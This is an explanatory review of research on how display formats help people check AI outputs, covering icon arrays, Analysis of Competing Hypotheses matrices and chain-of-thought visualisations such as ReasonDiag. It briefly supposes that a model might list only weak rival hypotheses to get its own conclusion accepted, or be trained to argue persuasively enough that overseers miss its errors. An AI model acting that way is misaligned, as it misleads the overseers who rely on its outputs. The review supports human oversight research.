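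An eye-tracking study by Ottley and colleagues (also summarised by Bancilhon and colleagues) suggests that people find relevant information more easily in a picture but extract it more easily from text. If so, showing both could be worthwhile despite the effort of moving between them.

Mental load is another possible explanation. A problem with several groups takes up *working memory*, the small store that holds information while a person uses it, and a picture might relieve this load or add to it. Bancilhon and colleagues tested this by showing people a problem as text, as an icon array, or as both. In one condition, people also had to remember a pattern of four dots while they solved the problem. If a format demands a lot of working memory, remembering the dots should hurt performance more with that format. In the first experiment, 299 people each solved one problem, either with or without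 the dots. In the second, 152 people each solved one problem with the dots and one without.

| People who answered correctly | Text | Icon array | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no dots | 32% | 43% | 49% |
| Experiment 1, remembering dots | 34% | 57% | 39% |
| Experiment 2, no dots | 22% | 47% | 42% |
| Experiment 2, remembering dots | 26% | 42% | 52% |

Remembering the dots made no reliable difference with any format. The formats may require similar amounts of working memory, but the dots may also have been too easy to remember, and people working at home could have written them down. This part of the test is therefore weak evidence about mental load.

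A separate test of working memory gave better evidence. In the first experiment, people with below-average working memory made larger errors with text than with the icon array, while format made no reliable difference for everyone else. People with low working memory also reported less frustration and time pressure with text and picture together than with text alone. These results suggest that pictures reduce the load on people with the least working memory, but the evidence is indirect because working memory correlates with other abilities.

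The table also suggests that pictures help. The differences in correct answers weren't statistically significant in the first experiment, but combining the two rows without dots gives about 27% correct for text, 45% for the icon array and 46% for both. With around 100 people in each group, the advantage looks real, and it contradicts the idea that putting text beside a picture cancels the picture's benefit. Unlike in the 2012 study, people answered in two steps, first saying how many would test positive and then how many *of those* had the disease. Perhaps a picture helps more when the question specifies which group to look for.

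*Spatial ability*, the skill of picturing and mentally rotating shapes, may explain why results vary so much between people. Psychologists often measure it by asking people to imagine how a folded sheet of paper with a hole punched in it would look when unfolded. In the 2016 study by Ottley and colleagues, people with high spatial ability did better with a picture alone than with text alone. Micallef and colleagues found almost no relationship between spatial ability and accuracy, but Bancilhon and colleagues found one. The effect of layout may also depend on spatial ability. Mosca and colleagues found that people with low spatial ability did worse when the symbols in an icon array were randomly ordered than when they were grouped, by somewhere between 4 and 18 percentage points. People with high spatial ability did about equally well with both layouts. Grouping the symbols therefore seems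 safer if a designer doesn't know who will use the display.

### Interactive displays and packs of cards

Interactive features, which might help if the problem is matching text to picture, did not improve accuracy in Mosca and colleagues' first experiment with the 100-person problem. The 472 participants saw an icon array that was either fixed or had checkboxes for hiding groups of people, such as everyone who tested negative. With checkboxes, 53% answered correctly, compared with 57% for the fixed version.

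Only 43% of the people with checkboxes used them. Of those who did, 70% answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who didn't. People who bother to click are probably also trying harder, so we can't conclude that clicking caused the difference.

A second experiment with 1,980 new participants tested two kinds of checkboxes, labels that participants dragged onto the picture, pop-up labels, and highlighting of a group when the mouse passed over the matching text. None of them improved accuracy over the fixed picture. Highlighting seemed to harm people with high spatial ability, whose accuracy was 9 to 30 points lower than with the fixed picture. Mosca and colleagues suggest that highlighting overloaded them. But the fixed-picture group came from the first experiment, which paid $1.80 instead of $0.80 and had a separate page of instructions, so differences in effort or preparation could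 explain some of the gap.

Physical cards, by contrast, helped people solve more problems. Vallée-Tourangeau, Abadie and Vallée-Tourangeau (2015), in *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, asked people how many of the pupils who wear glasses watch too much television. Some participants received a pack of 20 cards, one per pupil, with a television or a bicycle on the front and a child with or without glasses on the back. When the text gave counts, people solved 73% of problems with the cards and 52% with only pen and paper. When it gave probabilities, they solved 57% with the cards and 9% without.

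The second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pack of 20 cards gave people natural frequencies (counts), while the others had only percentages. Mosca and colleagues similarly criticize an earlier experiment in which an icon array with checkboxes beat plain text. The array came with counts, while the text used probabilities.

A further experiment with 40 students removes this problem. Half handled the cards, while the other half looked at a picture of the same cards and had to keep their hands still. The students who handled the cards solved 77% of the problems, and those who looked at the picture solved 52%. How absorbed the students said they felt didn't account for the difference. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to pictures, since people reading a display can normally point at it and make notes.

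Cards most likely helped when checkboxes didn't because people had to sort the shuffled cards into groups themselves, for example by separating the children with glasses and then turning those cards over. On the screen, the software had already placed every symbol, and people could only hide, reveal or highlight predefined groups. Video recordings of 20 students support this explanation. Students who solved the problems spent more of their time laying out and rearranging the cards, while less successful students spent more of it holding, touching or pointing at them. However, successful students may simply have known what to do with the cards, so the recordings can't show that rearranging them caused the success.

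The settings also differed. An experimenter gave participants the cards in person, told them that cards had been shown to help, and in some experiments stayed to watch. Most online participants with checkboxes ignored them. An overseer with hundreds of outputs to check may behave more like the online participants. Sorting cards also takes too long to repeat for every alarm, so it might make more sense as training for people who will later read alarm statistics.

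### Numbers about a model and a model's reasoning

These findings apply most directly when an overseer reads numbers about a model, such as error rates, test results or a monitor's track record. If each of the 100 people in the icon array above stands for one run of an AI agent, the array shows a monitor that flagged 20 runs and was correct on 4 of them. Overseers would probably have similar difficulties with such a display, although most participants in these experiments were students and online workers with no experience of monitoring AI systems.

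In the experiments, every number was true, and the right answer followed from four counts. An overseer checking a model's argument for a diagnosis instead has to decide whether its statements are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. Larkin and Simon argue that layout helps mainly with search and recognition, which gives some reason to expect it to help less here, at least once the overseer has found the relevant steps.

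A model's argument is also harder to lay out than an icon array for the disease problem. The array's designer knows that the reader needs the people who tested positive and can group them together, but someone laying out an argument usually doesn't know which step is wrong, so it is much less clear what to group.

As in the experiments on counts, participants weren't asked to accept or reject a piece of work, so there are no error detection or false alarm rates. A neat diagram could help overseers find a flaw, or it could make a bad argument look more careful than it is, so that they need stronger evidence before rejecting it.

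A model can also draw a diagram incorrectly. Four of the 53 people who answered a follow-up questionnaire from Micallef and colleagues said they hadn't trusted the diagrams, because experimenters sometimes draw them incorrectly on purpose. Those diagrams were accurate, so the distrust only got in the way. An overseer has good reason to distrust a model's diagram, and then has to compare it with the text or the underlying data, which is the same matching work that may stop pictures from helping.

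## Matrices of evidence and hypotheses

A table can lay out an argument as well as numbers. Suppose an AI agent concludes that a software update caused a website outage. An overseer could list other possible causes, such as a hardware fault or a surge in traffic, and check each piece of evidence against all of them. The CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised a formal method of doing this for intelligence analysts, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Since 2004, US law has required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this kind. Most experiments have found that ACH doesn't make people more accurate, but parts of it may still be useful.

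### How ACH works

Heuer's worry was that analysts pick the explanation that seems likeliest, find evidence that supports it, and stop there, although much of that evidence may fit other explanations equally well. Few people can hold several hypotheses in mind while comparing every item of evidence with each of them, so Heuer had analysts do it on paper. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of Heuer's 1999 book on the psychology of intelligence analysis, sets out eight steps:

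1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see things differently.
2. List the evidence for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that should have happened but didn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along each row, marking whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Delete evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart, and reword or merge hypotheses where necessary.
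5. Work down each column, looking for evidence against the hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items that might be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

Evidence is *diagnostic* if it helps tell the hypotheses apart. Heuer's example is a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to show which illness the patient has.

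In a common version of ACH, analysts rate each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) and then add up only the negative ratings. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, give this example:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Evidence 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Evidence 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Evidence 4 | 2 | 0 |
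| Evidence 5 | −2 | −1 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −2 | −1 |

B wins because its total is closer to zero, even though four of the five items fit A very well and hardly anything supports B.

### Why the ranking can be wrong

Bayes' theorem counts evidence for a hypothesis as well as evidence against it. If the items are independent, each hypothesis's base rate is multiplied by the probability of seeing each item if that hypothesis were true, and the results are compared. Suppose that ratings of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 stand for probabilities of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. The probability of seeing all five items is then 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.066 if A is true and 0.5³ × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.026 if B is true. If A and B are the only possibilities and started out equally likely, A has a 71% chance of being true, but ACH ranks it second.

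The ACH ranking does better when one item almost rules a hypothesis out. If −2 meant 1% instead of 10%, B would be about four times as likely as A, and the ACH ranking would be correct. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from misapplying Karl Popper's idea of falsification. A single black swan disproves "all swans are white", but analysts usually ask about particular events, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, which one item of evidence rarely settles. One item rarely settles most explanations for a website outage either.

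ACH also doesn't account for base rates. If A's prior probability were 10% instead of 50%, its final probability would be 22% instead of 71%, but its ACH score would be the same.

Scores depend on how readily an analyst gives a −2, too. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count weakly against A and that three items count more strongly against B. All three give A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. For B, analyst X gives three ratings of −2, Y gives two of −2 and one of −1, and Z gives three of −1, so B's totals are −6, −5 and −3. X therefore ranks A first, Y has a tie, and Z ranks B first, although they agree about the evidence. (Mandel and colleagues accidentally swap X's and Z's rankings.)

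Heuer anticipated some of these problems. In the chapter, he calls the count of minuses "only a rough ranking" and suggests that analysts could write a probability in each cell instead. He also reminds them that they, "not the matrix, must make the decision."

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 UK intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. They randomly assigned half to train in ACH and then use it. The other half worked however they liked and had the training afterwards.

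The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and how common each of 12 traits was in it. For example, 90% of the Conda tribe are under 40, compared with 10% of the Acanda. The man had six of the traits and lacked the other six.

To find the right answer for the Conda, start with their 30% share of the population. Multiply by 0.90 because the man is under 40, by 0.25 because he uses social media and only 25% of the Conda do, by 0.90 because he doesn't practise a religion and only 10% of them do, and so on through all 12 traits. Doing this for each tribe gives the following results, if the traits are independent within each tribe:

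| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Chance that a member matches the man on all 12 traits (per million) | 9.3 | 4.1 | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| Base rate × chance | 0.46 | 0.82 | 2.56 | 1.71 |
| Probability that he belongs to the tribe | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |
| Traits on which fewer than half of members match him | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The last row is a simple version of the ACH score that gives each tribe one minus for every trait on which the man would be an unusual member. Three tribes tie for first place, although he is more than five times as likely to be Conda as Acanda. The second most likely tribe comes last. Counting two minuses for a trait that only 10% of a tribe's members share with him doesn't break the tie.

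Here is how the two groups did:

| | ACH | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation with the correct order of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the traits | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The error is the average gap between an analyst's probabilities and the correct ones, and picking numbers at random would give an error of 0.33. The ACH users were slightly less accurate than the control group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14). If the difference is real, a randomly chosen ACH user would do worse than a randomly chosen control group member about 62% of the time.

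Both groups' probabilities added up to far more than 100%. This is an example of the *unpacking effect*, in which people give more total probability to possibilities when they judge them separately than together. The analysts also judged whether the man came from a hostile tribe (Acanda or Conda) or a friendly one (Bango or Dengo), and those two probabilities added up to 95% with ACH and 98% without. The unpacking effect was somewhat larger with ACH, though this difference could be due to chance.

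ACH helped analysts recognise which traits were useful for identifying the tribe. In the control group, the analysts who were best at this also made more accurate final judgments, but among ACH users they weren't noticeably more accurate. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working along the rows makes analysts think carefully about each item, but gives them only a crude sum for combining the items.

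### What the analysts wrote down

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written work from this experiment. Only 5 of the 25 ACH users ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, as the method requires. Another 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The experiment is therefore a weak test of Heuer's scoring rule.

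It is also a weak test of the table, because most people in both groups had one. Without any prompting, 20 of the 25 people in the control group reorganised the information. Fourteen drew an ACH-style matrix, two drew a matrix with the hypotheses down the side, and four made a list.

| | ACH | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 traits | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
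| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Had tied ranks | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

(Some totals are smaller because not everyone in the control group wrote down enough to judge.)

ACH users were more thorough about the steps they had learned, but few of them used base rates, which aren't among those steps. Without base rates, the man would seem most likely to be Acanda, with a probability of 36%, when that is really the least likely tribe. Neither group did much better than the 25% they could have got by guessing.

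### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Organisations can fix some errors after people have made their judgments. Mandel and colleagues replaced each analyst's four probabilities with the closest set that adds up to 100%, which they call *coherentizing*. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each number falls by five points. Coherentizing cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. It also almost removed the difference between the ACH and control groups, which suggests that ACH users did worse mainly because their totals were more inflated.

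Averaging the adjusted judgments of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, which is 61% lower than the original figure. Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining the judgments of two or three analysts.

The 61% sounds better than it is. Ignoring the evidence and answering 25% for every tribe would have given an error of about 0.13, and copying the base rates would have given about 0.10. Mandel and colleagues also found that averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount, since the averages all approach 25%. The order of the tribes is better evidence for averaging, because it moved closer to the correct order as they combined more analysts but not as they combined more random numbers.

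When an overseer estimates how likely several explanations are, the interface can easily rescale the estimates to add up to 100%. Averaging estimates from different overseers takes more work, because at least two people have to check the same output.

### Evidence of doubtful quality

Real evidence is rarely as precise as the tribe statistics. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tested ACH with vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check, with a result such as "likely" a street artist, and two informants rated for reliability and credibility.

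These cases had no right answers, so Karvetski and Mandel first asked participants what probability they attached to each term and rating, and worked out what each participant should conclude from those numbers. People who used ACH came no closer to this standard than people who didn't.

ACH didn't make judgments more consistent either. Each case had a twin in which the evidence was the same but the two hypotheses had swapped places, so people should have swapped their probabilities. Their answers were off by 0.22 on average with ACH and 0.18 without it (p = 0.05). ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. An informant's claim that a participant thought was only 50% likely to be true should have favoured neither hypothesis, but such claims moved the ACH scores about a third as much as claims that were certain to be true.

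Karvetski and Mandel describe another experiment from 2020, in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent, and did so more when the overlap was more obvious. An overseer would make this mistake by counting three websites that copied the same press release as three pieces of evidence for a model's answer.

### Which way round to draw the table

All of these experiments tested ACH as a package. The best evidence about layout alone comes from an experiment with 161 staff and students at a UK university. The researchers gave everyone the same problems, each with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, and had already rated how consistent each item was with each hypothesis. Only the layout differed. Some participants saw an ACH-style matrix, some saw a matrix with the hypotheses down the side, and some read a paragraph about each hypothesis. With the hypotheses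 down the side, the example from earlier would look like this:

| | Evidence 1 | Evidence 2 | Evidence 3 | Evidence 4 | Evidence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Hypothesis B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The researchers designed one problem to reveal *confirmation bias*, which here means judging a hypothesis only by the evidence that supports it. People who did this would choose Hypothesis A, while people who also considered the contrary evidence would choose Hypothesis B.

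| Layout | Chose A (supporting evidence only) | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| ACH-style matrix | 34 of 55 (62%) | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Hypotheses down the side | 20 of 51 (39%) | 31 of 51 (61%) |
| Text | 37 of 55 (67%) | 18 of 55 (33%) |

(These counts follow from the published overall rate and significance tests.)

Layout had a statistically significant effect overall (χ² = 9.43, p = 0.009). After correction for multiple comparisons, only the matrix with hypotheses down the side stood out reliably (p = 0.003). The ACH-style matrix did not (p = 0.327), and text was borderline (p = 0.048). Heuer's layout was therefore hardly better than prose, but swapping its rows and columns helped considerably.

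The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that when each hypothesis has its own row, readers can finish with one before starting the next, so they have less to remember. The second is that people's eyes move more easily from side to side than up and down. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the text also dealt with one hypothesis at a time and produced the most confirmation bias. Readers may need both to see each hypothesis in one place and to have ratings short enough to compare at a glance, but the experiment didn't test this.

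Two further problems tested whether people respond to the credibility of evidence. People who did so should have chosen Hypothesis A in the first problem and B in the second. Among those who chose A in the first, 77% switched to B with the ACH-style matrix, 78% with the matrix that listed hypotheses down the side and 75% with text, so the researchers found no effect of layout. However, this comparison leaves out people who chose B in the first problem, who made up 35% of the text group but only 18% and 15% of the two matrix groups. Among all participants, about 49% answered both problems as expected with text, compared with 63% and 66% with the matrices. The gap could be due to chance, but it is weak evidence that either matrix makes it easier to take credibility into account.

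This experiment provides only limited evidence because the main result comes from a single problem, the researchers didn't preregister the study, and most participants were young women at one university. People who chose B may have looked only at contrary evidence, which is also a mistake.

Professionals may gain less from a better layout. In a second study, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets solved similar problems with the ACH-style matrix. Only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, while 66% weighed both supporting and contrary evidence and 15% used only contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes. Of those who weighed both, 98% responded to the credibility of the evidence, compared with only 3 of the 9 who used contrary evidence alone. That group is very small, but the result does not support keeping the scoring rule.

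### The case for ACH

Some research supports ACH. In a 2000 comparison, Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, found that structured analysis had significant advantages over less formal approaches (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). In 2017, Stephen Coulthart reviewed 12 structured techniques and judged that ACH works and that the research behind it is highly credible.

Mandel and colleagues reply that the studies available to Coulthart were small, often lacked a suitable control group and rarely measured accuracy. One of the more favourable results comes from a 2008 experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in experienced analysts, who had less of it to begin with. The experiment had only 24 participants, and ACH didn't make them more willing to change their minds. In Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiments,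 which Karvetski and Mandel summarise, ACH did not reduce confirmation bias.

Another defence of ACH is that the tribe task was too neat, because real analysts don't receive a complete list of hypotheses and exact statistics. Mandel and colleagues answer that if ACH doesn't help with an easy problem, there is no compelling reason to expect it to help with a harder one. This answer is persuasive about the scoring rule, which would work even less well with messy evidence, but less so about the duty to consider alternatives. The analysts received all four hypotheses, and everyone in the control group listed them, so the task couldn't test whether ACH helps people think of possibilities they would otherwise miss.

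Heuer gives an example of this kind from 1998, when US intelligence saw no sign that India was about to test a nuclear weapon, and India then tested one. Heuer argues that analysts using ACH would have listed the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding it, and would have realised that a lack of visible preparations was no evidence against it. He makes this argument with hindsight, but it describes a real mistake that the experiments didn't examine.

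Heuer also admits that ACH can't guarantee a correct answer, and recommends it partly because the matrix leaves an *audit trail*, a record of how the analyst reached the conclusion. But the record is useful only if it is accurate, and 9 of the 25 ACH users in the tribe experiment reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix.

### What an interface could borrow

ACH combines a table, a scoring rule and a requirement to consider alternatives. An interface for checking AI conclusions could use any of these without the others.

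The scoring rule in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, isn't worth borrowing. It discards useful evidence, and most trained analysts didn't follow it. Overseers may still come across it, because developers have begun to give it to language models. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for how well models generate hypotheses, includes ACH and this rule among the analytic skills it supplies. An overseer who receives a ranking like this should check the individual ratings and not rely on the totals.

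The table is worth testing with one row for each hypothesis. For the website outage, the rows could be the update, a hardware fault and a surge in traffic, and the columns could be the error logs, the time of the first complaint and the number of visitors. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which people and a language model build arguments from a set of documents. The system compares rival claims in a matrix that instead has a row for each piece of evidence, as in ACH, and users can overrule the model's view of whether an item supports a claim. Vink and colleagues evaluated it with four experts and three worked scenarios, so they don't know whether it makes anyone more accurate.

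In the UK experiment, the researchers had filled in the ratings, and participants could take them as given. But if the model that reached the conclusion also fills in the table, its mistakes may reappear in the cells, and the overseer has to check each cell as another claim. This would be easier if the cells linked to the evidence and briefly explained the rating than if they contained only numbers.

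Research outside the ACH literature gives some support for requiring people to consider alternatives. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment in which people were less inclined to dismiss conflicting evidence if they first imagined how they would have reacted had it pointed the other way. Experiments on *evaluative AI* have had mixed results. In this approach, which Tim Miller proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the system offers evidence for and against each hypothesis and needn't recommend one.

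*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) asked people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it, while others saw the evidence about all three prices but no prediction. The second group made better decisions and over-relied on the AI less, but under-relied on it slightly more. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant improvement when people judged whether someone earned more than the median income. However, these people had to click to see the evidence for and against, and they engaged with it only superficially. This suggests that an interface should show the alternatives by default, although the two experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure that the clicking explains the different results.

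If the model chooses the alternative hypotheses, it may list only weak ones, either to get its own conclusion accepted or because it overlooked the right explanation. The overseer could write down at least one other explanation before seeing the model's list, or a second model could suggest some.

Listing alternatives could also make overseers too suspicious. Heuer notes that ACH commonly makes people less confident in their first conclusion, and the unpacking effect suggests that five rival explanations will seem more probable in total when listed separately than when grouped as "something else". Overseers might then reject more wrong conclusions only because they have become more willing to reject any conclusion, including correct ones. The experiments on ACH can't settle this, because participants were never asked to accept or reject a finished conclusion. A test with AI outputs would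 need to include many correct conclusions, each with a list of plausible rivals.

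## Reasoning shown as steps, code or graphs

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. An overseer can read this *chain of thought* to find where an answer went wrong, but the chain is often long and badly organised. Researchers have tried showing it as separate steps, code or a graph instead. In the main experiment, people found more errors with all three formats, though the experiment barely measured how often people rejected correct reasoning.

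### Why a long chain of thought is hard to check

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to look for errors in a chain of thought. Several complained that it was too long, and four had trouble tracing its conclusions back to their premises.

Reasoning written as text is hard to check partly because it rarely shows which steps depend on which. Step 60 may rely on steps 4 and 31, and an overseer has to find both, which is search in Larkin and Simon's sense, before judging whether step 60 is right.

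Models also go back and revise what they wrote, so the overseer has to check that step 45 didn't correct step 31. Repetition can also make a claim look more certain than it is. In one chain, the model was working out how many at-bats the New York Yankee with the most walks had in 1977. It first recalled some statistics, adding "but I'm not sure", then treated them as established in later steps without new evidence. It also collected facts about one candidate, Roy White, but dropped them before making the comparison it needed. An overseer who read only the last few steps would miss both problems.

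Changing how a model's reasoning is laid out can't restore missing content. According to Chen and colleagues, in March 2026 OpenAI and Google gave users only summaries of their models' reasoning, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full text. Even the full text may differ from the process that produced the answer. Checking every step is useful because it tests an argument for the answer, but it may not show the overseer why the model gave that answer.

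### One solution in four formats

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities and excluded four who were unusually fast or slow. Each of the other 125 judged ten solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, all shown in one randomly assigned format, with no time limit. They marked each solution correct or incorrect and had to name the faulty step in any they marked incorrect.

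One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 120 inches, or 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. The formats present such a solution in these ways:

- **Plain text:** all the steps as paragraphs, one after another.
- **Stepwise text:** the same kind of text, with one step on the screen at a time.
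- **Pseudo-code:** a line for each calculation, such as "width_ft = 60 / 12", with a panel that tracks the value of each variable.
- **Graph:** quantities as nodes and operations as the links between them, running from left to right.

The last three formats were interactive. They also showed the problem beside the solution, summarised its key numbers, gave each variable its own colour and let students move back and forth through the steps.

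| | Plain text | Stepwise text | Pseudo-code | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step found | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |

Students were more accurate and better at finding the faulty step with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. Accuracy did not differ reliably among the three, and time did not differ reliably between any two formats. Students were most satisfied with the graph but preferred the stepwise text for studying mathematics.

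### How far to trust the result

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, which is better than the average in any of the four formats. The graph format's higher accuracy could therefore mean that students were better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, or only that they were more willing to reject solutions. Each student saw one correct solution, so each format had only about 31 cases in which a student could wrongly reject a correct solution.

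Students caught more errors with the graph than with plain text, whatever their false alarm rates were. This follows from the published figures, because accuracy in this experiment equals 0.9 × H + 0.1 × (1 − F), where H is the error detection rate and F the false alarm rate. With plain text, H must lie between 70.6% (if nobody rejected the correct solution) and 81.7% (if everybody did). With the graph, it must lie between 84.0% and 95.1%, which is entirely above the plain-text range.

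The students' discrimination may not have improved, though. If the false alarm rate was 5% with plain text and 13% with the graph, a difference of only two or three students, d′ would be about 2.2 for both.

The results for finding the faulty step are better evidence of a real improvement. Someone who rejects a solution without knowing what is wrong has to guess among four to seven steps, and will be right at most a quarter of the time. So even if people who saw the graph were more willing to reject solutions, that could explain only a few points of the 19-point gap between plain text and the graph.

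It is much less clear how much of the gain comes from the graph itself. The stepwise text had the same summary, colours and controls as the graph, and students were 7.1 points more accurate with it than with plain text. The graph added another 5.0 points, which could be due to chance. Cognitive fit gives some reason to expect a graph to help, since checking a solution involves working out how quantities relate. A proper test would have to give every format the same extras.

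The paper also contains reporting errors. It gives the same test statistic, 13.12, for accuracy, for finding the faulty step and for time. Three different outcomes would almost never produce the same number, so at least two of these are presumably copying mistakes. The one for time is especially doubtful, because the average times differ by at most 7 seconds and the standard deviations are around 40 seconds. One pairwise comparison of formats gives U = 300.8, which is impossible because U must be a multiple of 0.5. The percentages may well be right, but someone should recalculate the tests from the raw data.

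Finally, the errors were planted in short solutions to problems well below the students' level. A model's own mistakes may be harder to spot, especially if its training has made it more persuasive, as in the study by Wen and colleagues.

### When people prefer the wrong format

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, got a less favourable result for structured reasoning. They showed 50 people six kinds of written reasoning about the same problem, some with a planted error. Here are three of them:

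| | False alarm rate | Faulty step found | Favourite format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Sub-questions answered in turn | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |

More people chose the plan as their favourite than any other format, although they were much worse at finding errors in it than in an ordinary chain of thought. The sub-questions got the most votes for making errors easy to locate, but had the highest false alarm rate of the six formats.

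The false alarm rates are consistent with about 2 false alarms in 26 judgments for the ordinary chain and 5 in 24 for the sub-questions. With so few judgments, the difference could easily be chance, and Lim and colleagues report no significance tests. The gap in finding the faulty step is harder to attribute to chance. But the model wrote each version from scratch in response to a different prompt, so length and wording varied along with the structure, and some planted errors may have been more obvious than others.

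Lim and colleagues tested six ways for a model to organise its reasoning, all in text, so their results don't contradict the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who redrew existing solutions. Lim and colleagues' results are a warning against adding structure just because users ask for it.

### Mapping premises

ReasonDiag, the system that Chen and colleagues built after surveying their nine users, makes the dependencies between steps visible. It constructs a *premise tree*, which records the earlier steps that each step relies on. (Strictly it is a graph, because one step can support several others.) Suppose that someone asks how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025, and the model reasons as follows:

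1. Hubble launched in 1992.
2. So we compute 2025 − 1992.
3. The answer is 33.

The system splits the chain into sentences, and a language model labels each one by its role, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating or expressing doubt. The system sets aside sentences that make no checkable claim. The language model then links each remaining sentence to the earlier ones it directly relies on. Here step 2 relies on step 1, and step 3 relies on step 2.

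To check the facts, a tool searches the web and flags step 1, because Hubble launched in 1990. The tool also flags claims for which it finds conflicting evidence or none. To check the logic, a language model translates each step and its premises into formulas, and the constraint solver Z3 tests whether the step follows. Steps 2 and 3 pass this test, but the system marks them as affected by an earlier error. An overseer can then see that correcting the date would fix the whole chain.

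The interface shows the results in two linked diagrams. In the *arc diagram*, the steps are arranged along a horizontal line. Red arcs run forward from each error to the steps it affects, and grey arcs run back from expressions of doubt to the steps the model is reconsidering. In the *node-link diagram*, the steps are circles grouped into sections, each with a short summary, and lines connect premises to conclusions. Clicking on a flagged step shows the evidence against it or its premises and scrolls the original text to the same place.

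Annotators labelled the errors in 13 reasoning chains, which contained 1,171 checkable sentences in total. On average, ReasonDiag flagged 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of its flags were right. GPT-5, when asked directly whether each sentence was wrong, flagged 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were right. Chen and colleagues accept ReasonDiag's extra false flags because a missed error can force users to search the entire chain.

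The tree can also spread a mistake from one step to others. In one chain, the model correctly wrote that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers (for example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 = 21 − 6). The fact-checker found a similar but different claim and treated it as a refutation, and the system flagged 18 steps in a row. About 44% of all false flags came from errors passed along the tree. An overseer who traces the 18 flags to their source can dismiss them all with one check, but an overseer who rejects the answer because so many steps are red would have done better without the diagram.

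### Two studies with 16 people each

Chen and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had used ReasonDiag to examine two reasoning chains. A mathematics student followed red lines from a wrong final answer back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. On average, participants rated ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. They had more trouble where many lines crossed, and one said that "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

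Nobody checked the same chains as plain text, so the interviews can't show that ReasonDiag made people more accurate. Both chains also contained errors, so the interviews didn't test whether participants would wrongly reject a sound one.

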